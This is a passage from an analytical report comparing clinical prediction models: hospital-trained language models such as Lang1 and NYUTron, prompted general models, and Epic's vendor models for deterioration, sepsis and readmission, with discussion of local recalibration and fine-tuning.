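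Results from fine-tuning on one task and testing on another support this explanation. Lang1-1B reached 0.84 for death after fine-tuning on readmission alone, with no labelled deaths. But fine-tuning on any other single task never raised its score for insurance denial above 0.61. The version fine-tuned only on denial scored 0.30 for death, far below chance, so patients with a higher predicted risk of denial were more likely to survive.

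The comorbidity results are harder to explain. The Charlson index follows a published formula that a general model should have learned, yet no zero-shot model scored above 0.717 on any task except predicting death. One possible reason is that NYU computed the labels from the diagnosis codes recorded for each stay, and more than two-thirds of the stays scored zero. A model could correctly identify a chronic illness in the note and still be marked wrong because nobody had coded it.

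### Labels did more than notes

Unlike a prompted model, Lang1 was pretrained on NYU notes and fine-tuned on labelled NYU cases. The next table separates the effects of the two. Llama-3.2-1B is a small general-purpose model from Meta. In both fine-tuned columns, the models were tuned separately for each task.

| AUROC at NYU | Lang1-1B before fine-tuning | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | Lang1-1B, fine-tuned |
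|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Death in hospital | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Length of stay | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Comorbidity index | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Insurance denial | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Lang1's zero-shot scores on these tasks stayed close to chance throughout pretraining, although its reading comprehension improved steadily. Fine-tuning then added 22 to 44 points. The general model, fine-tuned on the same labelled cases, finished 1 to 5 points behind Lang1. On insurance denial, where prompted models did worst, a hospital could have come within about two points of Lang1 by fine-tuning a free model on its own claims.

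This gap looks much bigger in the revised paper because it lists fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B at an average of 0.724. That figure appears to be for one copy of Llama fine-tuned on all five tasks together. Copies tuned separately for each task average about 0.83. Joint training lowered Llama's average by 10.4 points and Lang1's by only 0.4. So Lang1's advantage is large for a hospital that wants one model for all five tasks, but small for one that is willing to maintain five models.

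The 70-billion-parameter Llama could probably have done better too, since its average of 0.805 is below that of the separately tuned small Llama. NYU lacked the memory to adjust all its parameters and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small addition to it. For a weight matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, one *d* × *r* and the other *r* × *d*, and adds their product to the original. NYU chose *r* = 8, so for a matrix with *d* = 8,000, LoRA trains 128,000 numbers instead of 64 million. NYU also applied LoRA to only some of the matrices. The lead of 3.64 to 6.75 points seems to be over this model, and training more parameters might have reduced it.

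Pretraining still helps somewhat when labels are plentiful. A copy of Lang1-1B trained to predict readmission from the labelled notes alone, without pretraining, scored 4.71 points lower (7.03 in the November version). That puts it at about 0.72, level with fine-tuned Llama. So with 362,259 labelled notes, pretraining on nine trillion tokens of general text gave Llama little or no advantage over a model with no pretraining.

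Pretraining on hospital notes helps much more when labels are scarce. With 100 labelled cases, Lang1-1B scored 17.9 points higher than a version of Llama-3.2-1B given extra training on biomedical text.

None of this shows that the notes have to be the hospital's *own*. Apart from NYUTron, the models compared with Lang1 were trained on general or biomedical text, so Lang1's lead could come from clinical notes in general. The NYUTron study offers better evidence because it included a model, almost certainly GatorTron, pretrained partly on University of Florida notes. After fine-tuning on all of NYU's readmission labels, the Florida model scored 0.801 and NYUTron 0.799. Models pretrained without clinical notes were 2.4 to 3.2 points below NYUTron. NYUTron led the Florida model with 1,000 labelled cases, but the lead disappeared as more were added. In 2023 Jiang and colleagues therefore advised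 hospitals with limited computing power to fine-tune a model pretrained elsewhere, preferably on clinical text, and that advice still looks sound after Lang1.

As a middle option, hospitals can continue pretraining an open-weight model on their own notes. Jiang and colleagues found that this was cheaper than training a model from scratch but that its gains levelled off sooner.

### Lang1 on Boston patients

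The team also tested Lang1-1B on MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston database that covers intensive-care patients. They fine-tuned it once on NYU cases and once on Boston cases, and did the same with Llama.

| AUROC on MIMIC-III | Lang1-1B, NYU labels | Lang1-1B, Boston labels | Llama-3.2-1B, NYU labels | Llama-3.2-1B, Boston labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.664 | 0.677 | 0.608 | 0.583 |
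| Death in hospital | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.831 | 0.773 |
| Length of stay | 0.652 | 0.648 | 0.616 | 0.552 |

Lang1 scored about the same whether the labelled cases came from NYU or Boston, and the gaps are within the margin of error. Llama did better with the NYU cases, apparently because NYU had 8.6 times as many labelled readmission notes as Boston. When the team cut the NYU set to Boston's size, Llama scored about the same with either set.

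Lang1 was an outside model in Boston, with no pretraining on Boston notes, but it still beat Llama at predicting readmission by 6 to 9 points. Some of what it learned from New York notes must therefore apply elsewhere. Its lead in predicting death, with NYU labels, was less than a point.

Readmission was hard for every model to predict in this population. Lang1-1B's best score was 0.677, well below its 0.767 at NYU. In the 2023 study, NYUTron scored 0.670 on the same Boston dataset after local fine-tuning, so a much larger model and corpus improved the score by only 0.007.

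### Weaknesses in the NYU comparison

The team that built Lang1 also built the test, from notes that outsiders can't obtain. They plan to let trusted researchers submit models for scoring, but so far the published results for Lang1 appear to come only from NYU. Some figures have also changed between versions. In a talk abstract from August 2025, the gap between Lang1 and zero-shot models was as large as 27 points.

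GPT-4o's score is the least reliable. The team's software could not access GPT-4o's internal probabilities, so they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. This allowed only eleven possible risk scores, so many patients tied, which usually lowers AUROC. To save money, they did this for only 1,000 cases per task, and at NYU's death rate 1,000 admissions include only about 18 deaths. For comorbidity, they used a single answer per case. GPT-4o may well rank patients better than its average of 0.595 suggests.

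The test may also understate DeepSeek R1's ability. R1 was designed to reason, but the test uses the probability it assigns to each answer letter, apparently without letting it reason first. Note length doesn't explain the zero-shot models' results. Lang1 used only the first 512 tokens of each note, and giving the zero-shot models the full text didn't significantly change their scores.

All the general models date from early 2025 or before and are now far behind the best. A current one might do considerably better on readmission or comorbidity. That improvement may not extend to insurance denial, because better reasoning can't make up for information about an insurer's habits that isn't in the prompt.

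The study also made no new comparison with models trained on structured data. It relies on an earlier result in which NYUTron beat tree-based models that used only a few inputs, so it is unclear whether Lang1 would beat good tree-based models trained on NYU's full structured record.

### Why ClinicRealm found the opposite

In ClinicRealm, prompted models beat fine-tuned ones on notes, but this only partly conflicts with NYU's result. ClinicRealm's cleanest note-based task was predicting death in hospital, the one task on which zero-shot DeepSeek R1 nearly matched Lang1. Both studies suggest that a hospital gains little from training its own language model to predict death. ClinicRealm did not test length of stay, comorbidity or insurance denial on notes, so it doesn't contradict NYU's results on those tasks.

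The results differ most on predicting readmission. GPT-5 scored 0.863 zero-shot on MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, which come from a Boston hospital, while no zero-shot model at NYU scored above 0.717. The fine-tuned models were much closer to each other. An earlier version of ClinicRealm reported 0.760 for fine-tuned GatorTron, and Lang1-1B scored 0.767 at NYU. The main question is therefore why zero-shot models did so well on the Boston data.

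The definition of readmission is probably part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues counted a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission, so the task was partly to predict death, which prompted models do well. Of their 200 test patients, 17 had died during the hospital stay itself. If those deaths were also counted, up to 17 of the 53 "readmissions" had discharge summaries that described the patient's death.

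That would not explain the whole difference. Even if GPT-5 had ranked all 17 above every patient who was not readmitted, it would have needed an AUROC of about 0.80 on the other 36 to reach 0.863 overall. Chance could account for some of the rest, since GatorTron's 0.760 had a standard deviation of 0.043 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.84. ClinicRealm also encouraged its models to reason before answering.

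ClinicRealm's fine-tuned models had far fewer labelled cases than NYU's, but this seems to matter less than it first appears. NYUTron's AUROC for readmission rose by only 2.15 points as its labelled cases increased from 10,000 to 392,336. ClinicRealm's fine-tuned models also couldn't read as much text, which may have hurt them more, since NYUTron's predictions became less accurate when NYU's researchers shortened long discharge notes.

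ClinicRealm did not include a model pretrained on the full notes of the hospital it tested on, so its finding that other models beat GatorTron does not show that they would beat an in-house model like NYU's. It also did not fine-tune its strongest models, though fine-tuning generally helped smaller ones such as Qwen2.5-7B.

*ReMedi* (2026), a study of a method for fine-tuning medical models, supports NYU's case less than it first seems to. It describes prompted models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, as little better than random at predicting death, readmission and length of stay, but it scored their yes-or-no answers, not their ranking of patients. Asked directly about death, Gemini answered "yes" for 99.6% of the patients who died and 99.2% of those who survived. Such answers are useless for an alert, but they don't show whether the model could have ranked the patients by risk. When Gemini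 reasoned first, its accuracy rose from 49% to 68% for death and fell from 63% to 50% for readmission.

### Fine-tuning a large open-weight model

If labels matter most, a hospital might do better to fine-tune a much larger model than Lang1. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, tried this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on MIMIC-III notes. They picked a moment in each hospital stay and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write questions about what might happen next, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. Gemini then answered the questions from the later notes. This produced 6,900 questions from 702 stays.

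Training again used LoRA. For each question the model wrote four lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability *p*, and training reinforced the ones that earned a higher log score:

score = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

As in the Brier score, y is 1 or 0. A prediction of 90% scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't, so a confident mistake lowers the score sharply.

| 500 test questions | AUROC | Brier score |
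|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 0.699 | 0.199 |
| gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned | 0.799 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.795 | 0.146 |

The fine-tuned model's lead of 0.004 over GPT-5 is too small to be meaningful in a test drawn from about 50 hospital stays. The improvement from fine-tuning is more convincing. Before fine-tuning, the model's Brier score was no better than the 0.200 it would have scored by giving every question the same probability.

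One reason for caution is that Turtel and colleagues work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software ran the training. Another is that Gemini produced the labels from the notes, and the researchers don't report that clinicians checked them. They also say they used validation results to choose which version of the model to report, but they assigned every question to either training or testing, so it isn't clear where a validation set came from.

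The model was not in-house in NYU's sense either, since no hospital built it and it wasn't pretrained on a hospital's full archive. But its training and test patients came from the same hospital, and training on about 650 stays raised a general model's score by ten points. A hospital with a modest number of records could try that before paying to pretrain its own model.

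## Do in-house models beat the prediction models sold with hospital record systems?

In-house models have beaten Epic's prediction models in most published comparisons on the same patients, usually by 0.05 to 0.10 in AUROC. But another company's product beat Epic's by a similar margin at Yale, so these results are better evidence that some of Epic's models are weak than that local training helps.

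### Epic's models away from Epic's test sites

Most of the evidence concerns Epic, whose record system had 41% of the US inpatient market in 2025. Patel and colleagues gathered 22 studies that together tested Epic's models on more than 2.3 million patients from other hospitals.

| Epic model | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest result | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 7 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.80 |
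| Sepsis, first version | 3 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.77 |

Epic's figures are higher for all five models, and the confidence intervals do not overlap for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care. But some of Epic's models perform about as well elsewhere as Epic reports. Its model for predicting death in intensive care scored 0.89 on 63,775 patients at the Mayo Clinic, compared with Epic's own figure of 0.90.

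The spread between hospitals matters more to a buyer than the average. Patel and colleagues measured it with a statistic called I²:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Here k is the number of results, and Q is the sum of their squared distances from the pooled average, each divided by that result's sampling variance. If the results differed only by chance, Q would be about k − 1 and I² about zero. I² was at least 93% for all five models. Large samples push I² up because they make even small differences statistically clear, so the range of results is easier to interpret. For sepsis, one study of nine hospitals in a single network found AUROCs from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The two worst results came from hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two best from hospitals where 4% or 5% did, so case mix probably explains part of the spread.

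The pooled averages also depend heavily on which patients researchers chose to study. Each result is weighted by 1 / (sampling variance + variance between hospitals). When hospitals differ this much, the second term is much larger than the first, so a small study counts almost as much as a huge one. The end-of-life model scored 0.82 on 215,731 people aged 65 or over, but 0.73 and 0.71 in two studies totaling about 2,150 cancer patients. The pooled 0.76 is close to the plain average of the three. For a hospital using the model on older patients in general, 0.82 is the better guide, though it is still well below Epic's 0.89.

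Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a ward patient will soon die or need more intensive care, seems to perform as well as Epic reports, but that depends on how researchers count its predictions. The index produces a new score every 15 minutes. An observation-level test treats each score as a separate prediction and checks whether the patient deteriorated within a set time, such as 12 hours. An encounter-level test uses only the highest score from each hospital stay. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues report in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (2023) that Epic first published an encounter-level AUROC of 0.801. In late 2022 Epic switched to observation-level testing, and its figure became 0.710. The studies that Patel and colleagues pooled used both methods.

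Byrd and colleagues ran their own test of the index at eight hospitals in the University of Minnesota's health system. It scored 0.759 per observation and 0.685 per encounter. The index ran in the background for five months, so clinicians could not see its scores and change the outcomes by acting on them, a common problem in such tests. At a threshold that caught half of the deteriorations, staff would have had to check 48 high scores to find one that correctly predicted deterioration.

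### In-house models on the same patients

A vendor model's low AUROC does not show that a hospital could do better, because the outcome may be hard to predict. The next table lists comparisons in which an in-house model and one of Epic's scored the same patients. Epic's model was the End of Life Care Index at Stanford and the Deterioration Index everywhere else.

| In-house model | Test patients | In-house AUROC | Epic AUROC |
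|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford cancer model | 1,283 outpatients with metastatic cancer | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Michigan, PICTURE | 21,740 ward stays | 0.859 | 0.803 |
| Michigan, PICTURE | 607 stays with COVID-19 | 0.895 | 0.802 |
| Michigan, M-CURES | 500 stays with COVID-19 | 0.800 | 0.631 |
| UC San Diego, DETERIO | 13,750 inpatient stays | 0.775 | 0.721 |
| Vanderbilt, pager messages | up to about 22,000 ward stays | 0.724 | 0.773 |

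Doctors can use predictions of death within a year to decide which patients to ask about their wishes for future care. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025) compared Epic's index, which covers all adults, with a model Stanford had built for metastatic cancer. The patients attended Stanford clinics in 2021 and 2022, after the in-house model's training data ended, and 297 of them died within a year. The Stanford model did better in every age, sex, race and ethnicity group.

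The Stanford model had at least three advantages over Epic's index, and the study cannot show how much each one mattered. The model specialised in metastatic cancer, was trained on Stanford patients, and had 4,279 inputs that included phrases from clinicians' notes. Epic's index uses only structured data, and Epic warns in its documentation that the index lacks the stage of the cancer. Some of the Stanford model's inputs were very specific to Stanford. One of the most influential was the phrase "total by", which is common in notes that track tumour size for clinical trials. Patients often join those trials after standard treatment has failed. Gensheimer and colleagues expect their model would work poorly at another hospital.

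The paper also overstates how much better the Stanford model's alerts would be. With each model flagging 484 patients, the paper reports a PPV of 38% for Epic's index and 65% for Stanford's model. But 65% of 484 is 315, more than the number of patients who died. The paper's 75% sensitivity for the Stanford model implies about 223 correct flags and a PPV of 46%, still a useful gain over Epic's 186 correct flags.

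*Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, Ansari and colleagues, 2021) compared Epic's score with PICTURE, a gradient-boosted tree model that the researchers had developed on 131,546 Michigan hospital stays from 2014 to 2018. The main test used stays from 2019. The researchers paired each Epic score with PICTURE's most recent earlier score, so any advantage from fresher data went to Epic. PICTURE outperformed Epic's score, including when they used only predictions made at least 24 hours before the event (0.808 against 0.759) and when they reduced PICTURE's detailed data on oxygen support to a yes or no.

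PICTURE's lead was larger among patients with COVID-19, a disease absent from both models' training data. When each model's alert threshold was set to catch 45% of the deteriorations, PICTURE's PPV was 68% and Epic's was 58%.

The other Michigan comparison has the widest gap in the table, but much of it may come from the choice of patients and outcome. *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* (Mu, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) reported 0.631 for Epic's index on COVID-19 patients. Cummings and colleagues had found 0.802 for the same index at the same hospital, also on COVID-19 patients from 2020. Mu and colleagues included only patients who needed oxygen and had an early chest X-ray, and these patients are harder to rank by risk because they are more alike. They also counted starting heated high-flow oxygen as deterioration. That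 treatment accounted for 179 of the 218 events among their COVID-19 patients, and Epic did not train its index to predict it. M-CURES may well be the better model, but its lead of 0.169 is a poor guide to how the two would compare in predicting deaths and transfers to intensive care.

**San Diego.** *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Prediction* (Shashikumar, Le and colleagues, 2024) tested a neural network called DETERIO on patients admitted after its training period. DETERIO caught 45.5% of deteriorations, compared with 30.0% for Epic's index, at nearly the same specificity. Here too the outcome suited the in-house model, because the test counted severe breathing failure and the need for drugs that support blood pressure, the events DETERIO's developers had trained it to predict. A transfer to intensive care did not count by itself, although Epic trained its index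 partly to predict such transfers.

DETERIO scored 0.797 on randomly held-out patients from the training years and 0.775 on later patients. That drop is two-fifths the size of DETERIO's lead over Epic's index.

### Vanderbilt's model lost, but it still helped

Vanderbilt's model used only pager messages, the patient's age and the time since admission. Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, reasoned that nurses and doctors often tell colleagues they are worried before anything shows up in the structured record. They took 1.5 million messages about 111,346 hospital stays and trained a neural network on the ten most recent messages at each point in a stay. They left out messages from the three hours before a deterioration, because staff might already be reporting it by then.

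Epic's index beat the message model at predicting deterioration within 6, 12 and 24 hours, by 0.049 to 0.102. This is weak evidence of what Vanderbilt could achieve with a full in-house model, because the message model did not use vital signs or laboratory results. In 28% of the deteriorations, nobody had sent a message about the patient in the previous 12 hours.

A simple logistic regression that combined the message-based score with Epic's index predicted deterioration within 12 hours better than either score alone, reaching 0.797 compared with 0.773 for Epic's index. The size of the gain is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap and the combined model made predictions only when a new message arrived. But the correlation between the two scores was only about 0.3, which suggests that the messages contained information the index lacked.

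At Michigan, Mu and colleagues got a similar result by adding a model that reads chest X-rays. The addition raised the AUROC of Epic's index from 0.631 to 0.659, but raised that of M-CURES by only 0.006. A hospital that already runs a vendor's model may therefore get more for its money by adding data that the model doesn't use than by building a replacement.

### At Yale, another company's score won

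*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. None of the six was Yale's own. The best was eCART, a gradient-boosted tree model sold by the company AgileMD. The success of an outside product suggests that in-house models' advantage may not come from being fitted to local patients.

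The next table shows four of the six scores. NEWS, a public score from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, adds up points for vital signs, and a nurse can work it out by hand. The Rothman Index is another commercial product. The PPV column uses thresholds at which each score caught about half of the deteriorations. The last column shows the median warning time at a stricter threshold.

| Score | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
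|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 1 hour |

eCART came first at all seven hospitals, which ranged from major teaching hospitals to small community ones. Its lead over Epic's index, 0.087, was larger than PICTURE's on ordinary Michigan patients or DETERIO's in San Diego. Edelson and colleagues credit its design. Gradient-boosted trees cope well with missing values and with inputs that matter only in combination, and eCART also uses trends, such as the highest breathing rate in the past 24 hours. Epic's index is a form of logistic regression, a simpler method. A hospital team that builds a modern model could beat it for the same reasons, even with no benefit from local data.

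None of these studies tested eCART and PICTURE on the same patients, but both models have been compared with NEWS. PICTURE beat NEWS by 0.074 per observation at Michigan, and eCART beat it by 0.066 at Yale. The two margins are only loosely comparable because the hospitals and the definitions of deterioration differ, but they show no sign of a large advantage from local training.

PICTURE also seems to outperform Epic's index outside the health system that built it. *External Validation and Comparison of a General Ward Deterioration Index* (2023) describes a test at more than one institution, and Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, reports that PICTURE beat Epic's index at both Michigan and Hurley Medical Center. Neither model was built at Hurley, so the result there is evidence for PICTURE's design and suggests that a hospital team can build a model that others could use.

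The Yale study also has a conflict of interest, because AgileMD is among the authors' affiliations and some of the authors helped develop eCART. They calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from stored records, while the Epic and Rothman scores had run live, with any delays and gaps that involved. The conflict does not explain why NEWS beat Epic's index, since the authors had no product to promote in that comparison. At Michigan, however, Epic's index and NEWS performed almost equally, at 0.803 and 0.797 per encounter.

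### Readmission in Lucerne

For readmission, old and simple indices can match the vendor's model. *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model* (Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues, 2021) tested three models on at least 23,116 patients at the Cantonal Hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland. Epic's model scored 0.692, compared with 0.703 for LACE+, a Canadian index related to the LACE score used in the NYUTron study, and 0.705 for SQLape, a Swiss quality measure. The confidence intervals overlap, so the results are best read as a tie.

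Lucerne had no in-house model. The closest to one was SQLape, which was developed on 131,809 stays at 49 Swiss hospitals, including Lucerne. The Swiss data gave it almost no advantage over an index from Ontario. SQLape was built for a slightly different purpose, predicting readmissions that better care might have avoided, which may have made it somewhat less accurate here.

Epic's model was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had to convert its diagnosis codes, drug groups and laboratory values into Swiss equivalents, and they dropped one input. Even so, the model's score of 0.692 is within the range of 0.69 to 0.74 that Epic found in its own tests. Readmission may be hard to predict from this kind of structured data.

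Epic's readmission model has scored from 0.51, among patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home, to 0.76, at a hospital in Raleigh, North Carolina. Lang1 scored higher at NYU, at 0.77, but on different patients. Only a test of both models at NYU could show how much better Lang1 is there.

### How much to trust the in-house wins

In most of these comparisons, the people who ran the test had built one of the models. The same is true of much of the evidence about Epic alone. Patel and colleagues' meta-analysis pooled 15 results for the Deterioration Index, 14 of which come from papers that also presented a rival model or an addition to Epic's. The meta-analysis does not independently support the head-to-head results, because it includes several of the same numbers.

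Little evidence suggests that rival developers made Epic's index look worse than it is. Byrd and colleagues, who presented no competing model, reported an encounter-level result of 0.685 for the index, which is lower than most of the other results. The larger risk is that developers choose tests that suit their own model, even without meaning to mislead.

Gensheimer and colleagues at Stanford write that they did their study partly because they had noticed Epic's index making poor predictions for their own cancer patients. That was a good reason to check the index, but they were testing it on a group where they already expected it to do badly, and they had a specialised model ready for that group. The result is useful to a cancer clinic, but a comparison on all of Stanford's adult patients could have gone the other way, since the Stanford model was not designed for people without cancer.

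The choice of outcome can also favour the vendor. More than half of the events in the Vanderbilt study were calls to the rapid response team, and the hospital had been using Epic's index since July 2020. If a high score prompted a nurse to call the team, the score helped cause the event it was supposed to predict. Edelson and colleagues raise this possibility about an earlier Vanderbilt study that also counted such calls.

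A fairer test would train both models for the same outcome on the same local records. None of these papers describes doing that. Hospitals can now retrain newer versions of several Epic models, so the commercial models available today may perform better than the ones in these studies.

Patel and colleagues warn that hospitals may be less likely to publish poor results for Epic's models, which would make the pooled figures too high. The same bias applies to in-house models, because a hospital whose own model loses to Epic's has little reason to write a paper about it. Vanderbilt did publish a loss, but in a paper whose main result was that the combined model performed best. The share of published comparisons won by in-house models therefore probably overstates a typical hospital's chance of outperforming its vendor's model.

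## What is gained when a model trained elsewhere is adjusted to local patients?

In the studies that isolate the effect, adjusting an outside model to local patients raised its AUROC by about 0.01 to 0.02. Choosing a local alert threshold can greatly change how many sick patients a model catches, though it does not raise AUROC. Epic's sepsis model improved much more than 0.01 to 0.02 when hospitals moved to a second version tuned on their own records, but Epic had also redesigned the model, which probably explains much of the improvement.

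### Thresholds and recalibration

The simplest adjustment is to move the alert threshold. The hospital leaves the model's scores unchanged and uses data from past patients to find the threshold that catches, say, 60% of cases. This helps when a model alerts too often or too rarely for local needs. It can't fix a model that ranks patients badly, because any threshold that catches most cases will also produce many false alerts.

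Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities. The usual method fits two numbers, an intercept *a* and a slope *b*, to local patients whose outcomes are known:

log(p_new / (1 − p_new)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the original prediction and p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.25. The intercept raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk, which corrects a model from a hospital where the outcome was more or less common. A slope below 1 pulls predictions away from 0% and 100%, which corrects overconfidence. In the next table, an intercept of −0.69 halves the odds, and a slope of 0.5 takes the square root of the odds before the intercept halves them.

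| Original risk | Intercept −0.69, slope 1 | Intercept −0.69, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 7% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 80% | 67% | 50% |

For the patient at 20%, adjusting only the intercept lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.125, a risk of 11%. Adjusting the slope as well first raises the odds to 0.5, and the intercept then lowers them to 0.25, so the risk remains 20%.

Recalibration with a positive slope can't change AUROC, because it keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk. Moving the threshold can't change it either, because the scores stay the same. A hospital that checks only AUROC would therefore see no benefit from either adjustment, even if recalibration had corrected predicted risks of death that were twice as high as they should have been.

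### Refitting and fine-tuning

Refitting keeps a model's design and inputs but learns its parameters again from local records. This can change how patients rank by predicted risk, so it can raise or lower AUROC. *Prediction across healthcare settings* (2021) explains that the old parameters may not suit a new hospital because a test that is routine at one site may be scarce at another, so its result needs a different weight. Some inputs, such as an early-warning score that only some children's hospitals record, don't exist everywhere. Refitting needs far more data than recalibration because it estimates many more parameters than an intercept and a slope.

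A hospital can adapt an existing neural network by fine-tuning its parameters. In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) trained a small network at each of four English hospital trusts to detect COVID-19 in emergency patients from routine data, aiming for 85% sensitivity. They then tested each network at the other trusts unchanged, with a new threshold, and after fine-tuning. The next table gives the average results of the borrowed networks at each trust, alongside those of the network trained there from scratch.

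| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, unchanged or new threshold | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| AUROC, fine-tuned | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.925 |
| AUROC, trained there from scratch | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.902 |
| Sensitivity, unchanged | 76% | 67% | 71% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, new threshold | 80% | 79% | 88% | 86% |

At Portsmouth, the model detected 12 more of every 100 infected patients with a new threshold, while its AUROC did not change. Fine-tuning raised AUROC by 0.007 to 0.020.

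Training from scratch gave the best AUROC at the three larger trusts. Bedfordshire had only 1,177 patients, compared with more than 10,000 at each of the others, and networks first trained elsewhere did better there than the one trained from scratch. The confidence intervals at Bedfordshire are wide, but the result makes sense, since a model trained only on a small hospital's patients has less data to learn from.

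If a model was pretrained, a hospital can also continue the pretraining on its own records, which requires no labelled outcomes, before training the model for particular tasks.

### The first version of Epic's sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. It was a form of logistic regression with fixed coefficients, so hospitals could choose a threshold but could not retrain it.

The best-known independent test of Epic's sepsis model, the 2021 Michigan evaluation, found an AUROC of 0.63 and a PPV of 12%. Patel and colleagues report that it covered 38,455 patients and that the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases at a score of 6, the threshold Epic recommended. A lower threshold would have caught more cases, but it would also have added many false alerts because the model ranked patients by risk so poorly.

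One likely weakness was the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a rising score could simply reflect their suspicion. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Michigan evaluation that supports this. The model's AUROC there fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

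The alerts also came too late in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, again with a threshold of 6. Within a six-hour window, the alert had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis during their stay, the median warning time was zero minutes.

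### Version 2 at four health systems

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, built from gradient-boosted trees, that hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. All four had tuned the model locally before switching it on.

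| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Score that gave 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14% at 60% sensitivity. Version 2 was better at every site. It improved AUROC by at least 0.17 where version 1 had done worst, but by at most 0.08 where version 1 had done best.

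A hospital that retrains the model still has to choose its own threshold, because the same score meant different things at different health systems even after local tuning. Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a hospital's first evaluation of version 2. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and a larger share at the other three systems.

MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

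Even the improved alerts create a lot of work. When Wong and colleagues counted each score as a separate prediction, using the same thresholds, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 high scores to find one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. The model is also unreliable during a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. These patients made up between 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Tuning can't help them, though faster blood tests might.

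### How much came from local tuning?

None of the four systems tested version 2 without local tuning, so the study can't show how much the tuning added. In version 2, Epic had also replaced logistic regression with boosted trees, the method that scored best at Yale, and had trained the model to predict Sepsis-3, a definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure. Wong and colleagues judged both versions by Sepsis-3, although Epic had trained version 1 on a different definition.

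The comparison may also favour version 2 because its alerts were live while version 1 ran silently. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert that prompted those steps would have made its own prediction look correct. The effect was probably small, since sepsis was no more common after the switch than before it.

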